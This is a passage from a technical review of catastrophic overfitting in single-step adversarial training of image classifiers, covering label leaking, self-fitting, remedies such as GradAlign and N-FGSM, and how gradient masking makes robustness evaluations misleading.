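How flat the loss is depends on the scale. The training used label smoothing of 0.4, which sets the target probability to 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each of the other nine. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it can't fall below about 1.44 even for perfect predictions, and uniform guessing gives 2.30. For a loss of 1.8, a 7.5% change would be 0.135, about a sixth of the range between perfect predictions and guessing. That is still small compared with the drop in robustness, but it might be enough to push the weights in one direction over many batches.

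Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because a flat loss doesn't push the weights towards collapse. Pan says that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias in its drift, so random variation can't be the only cause. The training loss is a likely source of that bias. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse, and in their four-filter network the FGSM loss fell. The weights may first cross a nearly flat stretch and then reach a region where the training loss is lower, which keeps them there.

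#### Why the averaged weights stay robust

With averaged weights, the network kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% and a cosine of 0.75 to 0.83 throughout the collapse. Pan first had to recompute the statistics that the network's normalisation layers use to rescale their inputs, because with the old statistics the averaged network did no better than guessing.

The average is robust partly because it lags behind the current weights. A hundred batches after the collapse begins, the new weights make up only about 5% of the average. But in 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark by Pan and Yao, the average did not collapse during the 100 epochs of training. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did. At 128 images per batch, the average has a memory of roughly five epochs, so this lag alone is unlikely to explain these results.

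Pan argues that random drift cancels out in the average, which would be true if the weights fluctuated around a fixed point. If they follow a random walk instead, their simple average also drifts, with about a third of the variance of the walk's latest position. The robustness of the average therefore suggests that the harmful part of the drift often changes direction, but Pan's informal proof does not establish this.

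Pan tested a rule that replaces the weights with their average whenever validation PGD-10 accuracy falls more than eight percentage points below its best level. The rule was added to a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. None of the four runs with the rule collapsed, although so few runs can't rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. Resetting one vulnerable run at a fixed epoch worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the averaged weights, not from how Pan detected the problem. The rule did not stop plain FGSM training from collapsing, where the average eventually drifted as well.

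#### One channel or the whole network?

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found that much of a network's apparent robustness to FGSM can depend on a very small part of it. They removed one of the 64 first-layer channels from a collapsed ResNet-18, the one whose output varied most. FGSM accuracy dropped from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4 percentage points. In a network that had not collapsed, removing the corresponding channel lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points.

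Pan found no comparably small part of the network that held the lost PGD robustness. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised validation PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This is compatible with the result from He and colleagues, because removing the channel took away the false robustness to FGSM but did not immediately restore robustness to PGD. PGD accuracy recovered only after they trained the network further, and then only for some epochs.

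### What the remedies imply

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that a random start helps mainly by shortening the noise. To test this, they trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no random start. Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start. Both figures come from training runs they stopped early.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that length alone didn't explain the difference. They made noise with a random start, then stretched it to the length of plain FGSM noise. With a step of 0.75ε before stretching, training at ε = 8/255 didn't collapse and ended with 36.4% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for plain FGSM noise of the same length. The stretched noise lay closer to its random starting direction and further from the gradient's signs, so direction matters too.

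de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, provide stronger evidence against length as the main cause. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε to each value, takes a full FGSM step from there and doesn't clip the result. If the random noise and the step are roughly independent, the total is about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM noise. Yet N-FGSM avoided the collapse even at large budgets, where the usual random start fails. De Jorge and colleagues treat the random noise as a way of varying the training images, separate from the attack.

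Varied noise alone doesn't prevent the collapse either. In another of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, the step started from one random point but used the gradient measured partway towards another. The noise varied as much from one draw to the next as with an ordinary random start, but the collapse came earlier the further from the starting point the gradient was measured. One interpretation is that a random start helps only if the gradient describes the loss near where the step begins.

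GradAlign, the method that Andriushchenko and Flammarion built on their own account, acts on linearity directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

The penalty is zero when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point have the same direction, and λ sets its weight. Training must differentiate through these gradients, which makes it about three times slower than plain FGSM training. The penalty prevented collapse at every budget tested on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because changing the alignment removed the collapse.

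N-FGSM has no such penalty, but de Jorge et al. found that it left the loss surface smooth, much as GradAlign does, with a third of the computation. The successful remedies thus all preserve linearity, though their noise differs in length. However, He et al. found that aligning the gradient at the image with the gradient at the FGSM point, instead of at a random point, did not prevent the collapse. They suggest that the network can use information that it has itself put into the FGSM noise, which they call self-fitting. Zhao et al. similarly compare the noise to a backdoor trigger.

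Some images may also contribute more to the collapse than others. In a second paper, *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each training batch into four groups by the network's confidence in its predictions. They raised the noise budget to 16/255 for one group at a time and kept it at 8/255 for the rest. The network tolerated larger noise on high-confidence images but became more prone to collapse with larger noise on low-confidence images, most of which it already misclassified. This fits Pan's finding that images with small margins fail first, though the images that fail first may not be the ones that cause the collapse.

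### Multi-step training can fail too

Teymourian and colleagues describe catastrophic overfitting as more prevalent in single-step training, which leaves room for it elsewhere. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it in training with two steps. Their CIFAR-10 results under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, without early stopping, were:

| Training method | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
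|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The PGD-2 figure of 9.92% has a standard deviation of 14.00 percentage points over five runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. Adding GradAlign removed almost all of this variation. At the smaller budget, PGD-2 didn't collapse, and GradAlign brought no benefit.

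More steps don't help if each one is too large. He et al. trained ResNet-18 networks at ε = 16/255 with various numbers and sizes of PGD steps. With steps of 12/255 or more, increasing the number of steps did not prevent collapse. They also used seven PGD steps to choose the starting point for a final FGSM step. Training still eventually collapsed, although the network sometimes regained robustness for a while.

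One-step and multi-step training therefore differ in degree. The risk depends on whether the attack can still find harmful noise as the loss changes, and an attack with a few large steps may fail to find it for much the same reason as a one-step attack. A larger budget raises the risk because the linear approximation must hold over a greater distance. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 runs, plain FGSM training worked at budgets up to 6/255, and a random start extended this to 9/255.

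These limits depend on the training schedule and the dataset. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs instead of 30, plain FGSM failed above 5/255. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. They didn't have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so this reversal may be due to chance.

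### Networks trained on clean images

Pan's cosines, 0.82 and 0.00, both come from FGSM training, so neither describes a network trained only on clean images. Before the collapse, FGSM training had made the network partly robust and kept its loss nearly linear. After the collapse, the network resisted full-sized FGSM noise because it had trained on that noise. Training only on clean images has neither effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's standard network classified 94.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under PGD. The agreement between FGSM and PGD noise on such a network has to be measured separately.

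The results are more informative about networks that have barely trained, the kind that Zhang and colleagues' theorems cover. The high gradient alignment in these networks supports the heuristic argument that multi-step noise should be separable too, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the alignment at random points, not at the points PGD visits.

None of these experiments fitted a linear probe to the noise before and after the collapse, so they don't show whether class separability changed along with the cosine.

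## Label information in one-step noise

After catastrophic overfitting, a network often classifies FGSM-attacked images better than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute the noise, so the noise may carry that label to the network. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) described this effect and called it label leaking, before catastrophic overfitting had a name.

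### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. They attacked half of the 32 images in each batch and drew a separate random budget for each attacked image, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. One network trained on FGSM noise. Another trained on noise from a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label and instead moves the image towards the class that the network considers least likely. They then tested each network on the kind of noise it had trained on:

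| Noise in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM noise with ε = 8 roughly halved the error rate, from 23.4% to 11.3%. The test set had 50,000 images, so the noise must have corrected at least 6,000 of the network's mistakes. The least-likely-class attack lowered accuracy, as intended.

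Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it didn't. This measure is rough, because a label can also count as leaked if the attack without the true label is stronger. They re-examined the handwritten-digit network from Goodfellow's earlier paper and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than leaked labels, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaks.

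Their explanation is that a one-step attack changes the image in a simple way that the network can learn to recognise. The effect vanished with an iterative attack, and they wrote that this was presumably because its output is "more diverse and less predictable".

The network trained on least-likely-class noise also lost its robustness. Under an attack of ten small steps at ε = 8, it classified 23.5% of images correctly, compared with 26.4% for a network with standard training. When an attack succeeds this often, accuracy on the attacked images cannot exceed accuracy on clean images, whether or not the noise is diverse.

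### Leaking without true labels in training

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, objected that leaking can occur even if the network never trains on noise made with true labels. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using only least-likely-class noise. It correctly classified 92.3% of clean images and 95.2% of images under FGSM at ε = 16.

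The FGSM noise in this test used the true labels. Under the least-likely-class attack with the same budget, accuracy was 90.7%, slightly below the clean level. The FGSM result shows that a network can benefit from true-label noise without having trained on it, which is hard to explain if the network must first learn to recognise FGSM's pattern. It doesn't show that noise made without the true label can leak it.

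Kurakin and colleagues' own results show a weaker sign of the same effect. They trained one network on one-step noise aimed at random classes, and its accuracy under FGSM rose from 73.0% at ε = 2 to 76.5% at ε = 8, about the same as its clean accuracy of 76.4%.

Na and colleagues attribute leaking to the shape of the loss. They measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at the same image after FGSM, averaged over 128 test images. In a 20-layer network trained on least-likely-class noise, the correlation was negative, but only slightly and only for ε between about 1 and 3. When it is negative, moving further in the original direction tends to lower the loss, which is the overshoot from the two-variable example. The 95.2% came from a deeper network at ε = 16, so the measurement may explain how leaking begins better than how strong it becomes.

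The two explanations are compatible, because overshoot can pass the label to the network by making that label more likely. Suppose a network mistakes a cat for a dog. FGSM with the label "cat" moves the image in the direction that initially makes "cat" less likely. If the full step overshoots, "cat" ends up more likely, and the network may now give the right answer. If the attacker had used the label "dog", an overshoot would have made the network more confident in its mistake.

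#### Attacks that don't use the true label

Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with one-step attacks that don't use the true label. One option is to use the network's own prediction instead. This stops the noise from correcting the network's mistakes, but it makes no difference for images the network already classifies correctly, because their predicted and true labels are the same.

For example, He and colleagues' collapsed network classified 75.9% of clean images correctly and 99.3% under FGSM. It must have classified at least 75.2% of the images correctly both times. With predicted labels, those images would receive the same noise, so the network would still score at least 75.2%. The accuracy would no longer be suspiciously high, but it would still be far above the 0.1% the network scored under PGD.

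Changing the training attack can also prevent label leaking. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang, 2019) avoided it by combining a random start with a one-step attack towards the most confusing wrong class. The trained network was about as robust as networks trained with multi-step attacks.

### Noise made for random labels

Higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones doesn't prove that a label has leaked. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on backdoors, report a collapsed CIFAR-100 network that classified 39.4% of clean images correctly but 47.4% under FGSM at ε = 16/255. With only the random starting noise, which contains no label information, it classified 52.4% correctly. The network had trained on noisy images and may have become worse at classifying clean ones.

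He and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each image a random label, computing FGSM noise for that label, and counting how often the network predicted it. With ten classes, the prediction for an unattacked image matches the random label 10% of the time. In a healthy network the rate should be lower under attack, because the noise makes the chosen label less likely.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. After the collapse, the score rose to over 90% at ε = 16/255 and about 40% at ε = 8/255 on training images, with similar results on test images. Some matches happen by chance. If predictions that the noise doesn't determine match the random label one time in ten, the noise determines the prediction for about 89% of images at ε = 16/255 and 33% at ε = 8/255.

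He and colleagues call this self-fitting. At ε = 8/255, the noise usually can't override the image. But when the attacker uses the true label, the noise and the image point to the same class, so accuracy can reach 99.3% even though the noise alone would determine only a minority of predictions.

They also applied FGSM to one test image at step sizes increasing towards 16/255, repeating the attack with each of the ten labels. Small steps could fool the network, but near the full step the noise made the network favour whichever label the attack used, including wrong ones. The overshoot therefore does not depend on the label being correct.

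#### Cause or consequence?

He et al. argue that self-fitting could be a main cause of catastrophic overfitting. The timing only partly supports this. The random-label score kept rising after PGD accuracy had collapsed, so at least part of the self-fitting developed afterwards. At ε = 8/255, the network also lost almost all its PGD robustness without following the noise on most images. The collapse may need only a weak response to the label, which further training then strengthens.

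The response can depend heavily on a small part of the network. He and colleagues, who had shown this by removing one first-layer channel from the collapsed ResNet-18, repeated the test on a wider network, WideResNet-28-10, whose first layer has only 16 channels:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Change after removal | FGSM accuracy | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not collapsed | 76.4% | −19.9 points | 51.2% | −19.5 points |
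| Collapsed | 79.2% | −10.4 points | 99.5% | −92.4 points |

Again, removing the channel eliminated nearly all of the collapsed network's FGSM accuracy. It also reduced clean accuracy, so the network didn't use this channel only to recognise noise.

Lin, Yu and colleagues found in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that a network's earlier layers become distorted sooner and more severely than its later layers during the collapse. This is consistent with a change, starting in the first layer, in how the network processes faint patterns.

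### Label information that works on other images

The random-label test adds each noise to the image it was made for, so it doesn't show whether the noise would make the network predict the same label for a different image. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that after the collapse, noise made for certain inputs makes the network substantially more likely to predict the intended label when added to other images.

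The attack can even use FGSM noise computed from a plain grey image. It computes the noise once per class, treating that class as the image's label. A grey image contains no object, so any class information in the noise must come from the chosen label and the network's weights. The attack's effect rose sharply when PGD accuracy collapsed. It was much stronger at ε = 16/255 than at 8/255, but varied widely between training runs even at 16/255.

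The transfer result is stronger evidence of a shared label signal than the random-label scores are. A network could score 90% on the random-label test even if each image needed its own noise pattern for "cat", but transfer requires some part of the pattern to have a similar effect on many images.

The paper's remedy uses such inputs to estimate the shared signal and remove it during training. It also adds a form of label smoothing, so its robustness results alone can't show how much of the benefit comes from removing the signal.

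#### A trigger for each class

Zhao and colleagues tested for a shared signal in another way. They compared catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to predict a chosen class whenever an image contains a small pattern, called a trigger. If FGSM noise contains a trigger for each class, averaging the noise for many images of one class should make that trigger stand out, because the parts specific to each image tend to cancel.

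During training they kept a running average of the noise signs for each class. They then added a term to the loss that rewards noise for being far from its class average:

−α · ‖noise signs − class average‖

At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the added term raised final accuracy under PGD-10 from 0% to 34.0% for FGSM training with a random start, and from 11.4% to 37.3% for a related method that starts from noise accumulated over earlier epochs. Zhao and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the triggers exist.

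More varied noise within a class could also explain the result, even if the class average had no special effect on the network. A control could test this by rewarding distance from another class's average or from a random pattern of the same size. The formula also uses a sign function, which is flat almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation through it gives the weights no gradient. The term can work as intended only if the training code uses some approximation.

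A more direct test would add each class average to new images and count how often the network predicts that class. The grey-image experiments come closer to this test because they add noise to images the noise wasn't made for.

#### The link to unlearnable data

Zhao and colleagues describe catastrophic overfitting as a weaker form of what happens with unlearnable datasets. In both cases the network relies on noise that matches the label, but after catastrophic overfitting it still classifies many clean images correctly.

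They tested the comparison with a remedy designed for the collapse, a penalty on weights that lie far from the typical size in their layer. They applied it to ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable noise, using one noise pattern per class. Accuracy on clean images was:

| Limit on the unlearnable noise | No remedy | Weight penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.5% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
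| 6/255 | 10.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| 8/255 | 9.9% | 46.6% | 86.3% |

The penalty worked about as well as adversarial training for faint noise and took less than half the time, but it worked much less well for noise of strength 8/255. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network can connect stronger noise to the label without developing unusually large weights. Their comparison for faint noise is supported by the fact that the same penalty helps with both problems, although the problems may still have different causes.

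#### Planting the signal in the images

The label signal can also start in the training images. Ortiz-Jiménez, De Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature*, added faint features that indicate the class to these images. The added features could make one-step training collapse at budgets where it stayed stable on the original images.

The experiment changed the data but kept the training method, so it is good evidence that the features caused the collapse. An easy class signal helps a network classify clean images, but an attack can remove or reverse the signal if it is faint enough. Training therefore pushes the network to use the signal and protect it against FGSM. This experiment doesn't show that FGSM noise on ordinary images contains a class signal, since the signal was in the images before any attack.

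### Does the noise separate by class after the collapse?

Another of Zhao and colleagues' findings seems to point the other way. They compared the signs of the noise for different CIFAR-10 classes at ε = 16/255, at epoch 5, while training was stable, and at epoch 20, after the collapse. The classes were clearly separate at epoch 5 but overlapped completely by epoch 20.

The Wasserstein distance between classes, which measures how far the points of one group must move to turn it into another, was 0 at epoch 20. The classes also lay on top of one another on a UMAP plot, a flat map of high-dimensional data designed to keep near neighbours together.

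How can a network recover labels from noise that doesn't separate by class? One possibility is that the class signal is small compared with the differences between images. Suppose every noise value is +ε or −ε, and each class has its own fixed pattern of signs. Each noise value agrees with its class pattern 55% of the time instead of 50%, independently of the others. With 3,072 values:

- Two noises from the same class have an average cosine of 0.01, compared with 0 for noises from different classes. Chance variation is about 0.018, so distances between individual noises barely reveal the class.
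- A noise has an average cosine of 0.1 with its own class pattern, more than five standard deviations above zero. A linear classifier that knows the ten patterns would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

UMAP would probably show heavy overlap between classes here, even though a linear probe could sort the noise by class almost perfectly. An exact Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the distance between the class averages. If the averages differ, as the trigger explanation requires, the reported distance of 0 must be rounded or measured between simplified versions of the noise.

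Alternatively, the class signal may be a texture that can appear anywhere in the image, such as the autoregressive noise in some unlearnable datasets. A convolutional network could recognise such a texture because it applies the same filters at every position, even though a linear probe on raw pixel values would fail.

The findings therefore don't necessarily conflict, but none of them shows whether linear separability falls during the collapse. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed network had also trained for 15 more epochs than the network they compared it with, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that noise becomes less separable during standard training at the same learning rate, without a collapse. A network that remained stable until epoch 20 would be a better comparison.

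### Why leaking disappears with more steps

Kurakin and colleagues' conjecture seems to conflict with the evidence from linear probes. If multi-step noise were much less predictable, it should be harder to sort by class, but increasing the number of PGD steps from 5 to 100 made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Zhao and colleagues provide further evidence against the conjecture. They found that noises within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, and suggest that PGD finds directions more closely related to the content of the images. The noises came from differently trained networks, however, so the difference may reflect the networks as well as the attacks. Predictions within a class were more uniform in FGSM training, so a network can respond consistently to noise that looks diverse.

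The probe and leaking results are consistent if they measure different things. A linear probe's accuracy shows whether the noise contains a label signal that a linear rule can use. Leaking depends on whether the attacked network, with its existing weights, uses the signal to predict the right label. Multi-step noise could contain a clear label signal that the attacked network doesn't use, or that leads it to the wrong answer.

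A multi-step attack can produce such noise because it recomputes the gradient after every step. If a step moves the image to where the network does better, the new gradient gives a direction that raises the loss again. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it can't correct such a step.

A one-variable example shows how this could work. Let u be the noise, between −1 and 1, and give images of two classes the losses

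class A: L = 3u − 4u²

class B: L = −3u − 4u²

Both losses start at 0. PGD takes steps of 0.25 without a random start.

| Attack | Noise for class A | Noise for class B | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| PGD | +0.25 or +0.5 | −0.25 or −0.5 | +0.5 |

The sign of the noise gives the class for both attacks, so a probe can classify either kind perfectly. A probe fitted to FGSM noise would also work on PGD noise unchanged. But FGSM noise helps the network while PGD noise harms it, so the number of steps has changed the network's response without removing any label information.

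This explanation is an argument from several separate experiments, not an established result. It does fit two other findings.

The first concerns step size. In the example, PGD with a step size of 1 moves class A's noise from 0 to 1 and back repeatedly, and never raises the loss above its starting value. New measurements don't help if every step jumps over the harmful region. This fits He and colleagues' finding that extra steps didn't prevent the collapse when each step was large. If diversity alone prevented leaking, extra steps should have helped more.

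The second comes from unlearnable data, where researchers compute the noise once, against a separate network, before training begins. Networks trained on images with 250-step PGD noise relied on the noise so heavily that they misclassified most clean images. Multi-step noise is therefore predictable enough for a network to learn from. In adversarial training with PGD, by contrast, the attack recomputes the noise as the weights change, so the noise can change when the network starts to benefit from a pattern.

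Predictability may still affect whether a network learns to use one-step noise. Na and colleagues trained another 110-layer network on additional one-step noise from other networks. Its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 was 72.9%, compared with 95.2% without the extra noise, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.3%. All the training noise was still one-step, so greater variety seems to have reduced the leaking. Teymourian and colleagues find that noise with a fixed size and direction makes catastrophic overfitting worse. But varying the size alone isn't always enough, since Kurakin and colleagues drew a random budget for every attacked image and still saw strong leaking.

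Testing the argument would require both measurements on the same network. A researcher could save a network just before and just after the collapse, give every image a random label, and make FGSM and PGD-10 noise for those labels. A linear probe fitted to part of the noise and tested on noise from new images would show whether the random label can be recovered. The network's predictions would show whether it uses that label.

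If the argument is right, the probe should recover the random labels from both kinds of noise, but the collapsed network should follow only the FGSM labels. If the probe succeeds on FGSM noise and fails on PGD noise, Kurakin and colleagues' explanation would fit better, although a convolutional probe should then check for textures that a linear one misses. Recording the network's prediction after every PGD step would show whether the attack enters the helpful region and then leaves it, or never reaches it.

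## What the difference means for testing robustness

A successful attack proves that harmful noise exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't rule it out, because a better attack might succeed. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore only an upper limit on the share of images the classifier gets right under all noise within the budget. FGSM usually gives a looser limit than PGD, and on some networks its limit is too loose to be useful.

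Combining attacks gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy if the evaluator counts an image as robust only when every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another succeeds on images 31 to 70. Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but 30% under the two combined. Random restarts of PGD help in the same way.

### Robust accuracy as the number of steps grows

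The paper that removed the shared label signal from one-step noise also compared several older training methods. It trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one with PGD and AutoAttack. Three of its results, averaged over repeated runs, were:

| Training attack | Budget | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 90.98% | 38.66% | 28.91% | 19.47% | 0.00% |
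| PGD | 8/255 | 82.32% | 53.76% | 52.83% | 52.60% | 48.68% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 70.91% | 37.10% | 28.41% | 25.80% | 20.07% |

On the FGSM-trained network, every increase in the number of attack steps caused many more errors. An evaluator who stopped at ten steps would have reported 38.66% accuracy for a network with no robustness. If accuracy is still falling as steps are added, the attack hasn't finished and the latest score is too high.

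A drop in accuracy when an attack takes more steps doesn't necessarily mean that the network is masking its gradients. The PGD-trained network at 16/255 also lost 11.3 points between 10 and 50 steps, and part of that loss could be because ten steps didn't move the values far enough. If the steps had the common size of 2/255, ten of them could move a value by only 20/255, while the distance from one limit to the other is 32/255. From a uniform random start, 37.5% of the values would be too far from the limit they should reach to get there in ten steps.

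At 8/255, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points when the number of PGD steps rose from 10 to 50. This plateau suggests that running this version of PGD for more steps would find few additional errors. AutoAttack still fooled the network on another 3.9% of the images.

The hidden gap can be much larger. The benchmark by Pan and Yao includes SSAT, a one-step training method whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%, 51.7% and 51.5% under attacks of 10, 20 and 50 steps. These figures vary even less than the PGD-trained network's, but AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 38.3%.

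PGD can stall by cycling through the same points. This happens when it starts from the origin in the two-variable example, where ten thousand steps would do no better than ten.

Changing the step size doesn't always help either. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. They tested seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on adversarially trained networks. The attack tended to level off at a suboptimal loss whatever the step size. Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size as it runs, always reached a lower robust accuracy.

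That advantage isn't universal. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that APGD often performs about the same as PGD with a fixed step size, or worse. On ImageNet, ordinary PGD typically came within 1% of the robust accuracy measured with a set of attacks that needs much more compute. A plateau can therefore be close to the true robust accuracy, but we can't tell how close from the plateau alone.

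### When three or ten steps are too few

An attack can use several steps and still be weak. Pan tested FGSM-trained networks with both PGD-3 and PGD-10 during catastrophic overfitting. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86%, while the network failed under PGD-10. Anyone who relied on PGD-3 alone would have thought the network was becoming more robust.

PGD-3's three steps are too short to cover the full perturbation budget from the original image, so the two attacks differ in maximum perturbation size as well as in the number of steps. Running three steps of 4/255 would help show which difference mattered.

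Even a ten-step attack can fail to reveal a collapse. One of Pan's collapsed networks classified 43.2% of validation images correctly under PGD-10, but only 7.5% of test images under AutoAttack. Many training programs keep the version of the network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, so they may choose a collapsed network over a more robust one if PGD-10 accuracy overstates its robustness. The FGSM-trained network in the table was selected this way, which may be why its PGD-10 score looks respectable.

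Knowing that a network was trained with FGSM isn't enough to tell whether it is robust. Pan and Yao also trained ResNet-18 with FGSM for 100 epochs, but they applied weight averaging to every network in their benchmark. Their FGSM-trained networks scored 43.0%, 42.6% and 42.5% under the three PGD attacks and 37.3% under AutoAttack. The weight averaging probably explains most of the difference from 0%, since averaged weights often remain robust after the collapse.

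Comparing the directions of one-step and multi-step noise can expose some false scores. In Pan's network with 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction was only 0.055. Multiplying the PGD-10 accuracy by this cosine would have stopped the training program from choosing that network. But this check would have missed the collapsed network described earlier, which had a cosine of 0.854 and only 7.6% accuracy under AutoAttack.

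The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a poor warning sign. Pan found gaps of 15 percentage points in healthy training runs.

### How a network can hide its errors from an attack

The false robustness scores of collapsed networks are a case of gradient masking, in which the network still makes errors within the budget but its gradient no longer leads the attack to them. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 100 is a simple way to produce gradient masking. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and less for everything else. The multiplication raises the first two scores to 500 and 300.

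The highest score still belongs to the same class for every possible image, so the altered network makes exactly the same mistakes as before. But the probability of "dog" is now about e^(−200), or 10^(−87), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the probability of "cat" rounds to 1. The error at the last layer is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for every pixel, so FGSM adds no noise and PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it takes.

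The attacker can fix this by dividing the scores by 100 again, or by replacing the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the highest wrong score and the true class's score. The gradient of that difference doesn't vanish when the network becomes confident.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence. They distinguish three causes and give a remedy for each:

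- **No usable derivative.** A defence may process the image with an operation, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the operation normally but substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the operation barely changes the image, the attacker can simply skip it on the backward pass.
- **Randomness.** If the defence changes the image at random each time, one gradient describes only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradients from many draws.
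- **Very long computations.** If the defence runs a network many times in a row, the gradient may shrink to nothing or become enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the whole chain.

Training can also cause masking that nobody designed, as one-step adversarial training does when the loss stops being locally linear.

### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

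- A one-step attack fools more images than a multi-step attack.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- Random noise finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more errors.
- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies attacks on classifiers for voting. At ε = 255/255 an attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to 0%. None of the three multi-step attacks with cross-entropy loss achieved this on the ResNet-20 networks. One of them, a momentum attack, left accuracy at 16% on one network. One-step FGSM did reach 0% on another of these networks. The paper attributes the multi-step failures to gradient masking and concentrates on improving APGD to overcome it.

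A comparison between one-step and multi-step attacks is fair only if the multi-step attack can use the whole budget. The multi-step attack should also keep the most damaging noise it finds, since its last step may undo earlier progress.

This second point came up in a dispute over a defence called Sabre. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code breaks Sabre, and quotes the Sabre developers' answers to a list of standard checks. On the comparison with one-step attacks, the developers replied that multi-step attacks would do better if they changed only images that the network still classified correctly. If so, the multi-step attack was discarding noise that had already fooled the network, and the evaluators should have fixed the attack before reporting robustness.

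A network can still have gradient masking when PGD outperforms FGSM. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD does far better than FGSM, so the first warning sign is absent even though the FGSM gradient has become useless.

The most detailed set of checks is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini and colleagues. It advises evaluators never to use FGSM as the only attack. For multi-step attacks, it recommends doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and trying random starts, several step sizes and other losses. It also recommends attacks that don't need gradients, including one that uses only the predicted label. Running both PGD and the basic iterative method adds little because they are nearly identical.

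Gradient-free attacks are useful because they can succeed where the gradient is wrong or missing. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, performed well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence but failed against those that used substitute gradients or only the network's outputs. For a second defence, attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or nearly the strongest, which suggests that its robustness didn't come mainly from gradient masking. But at a budget of 16/255, substitute gradients sometimes worked better against this defence too.

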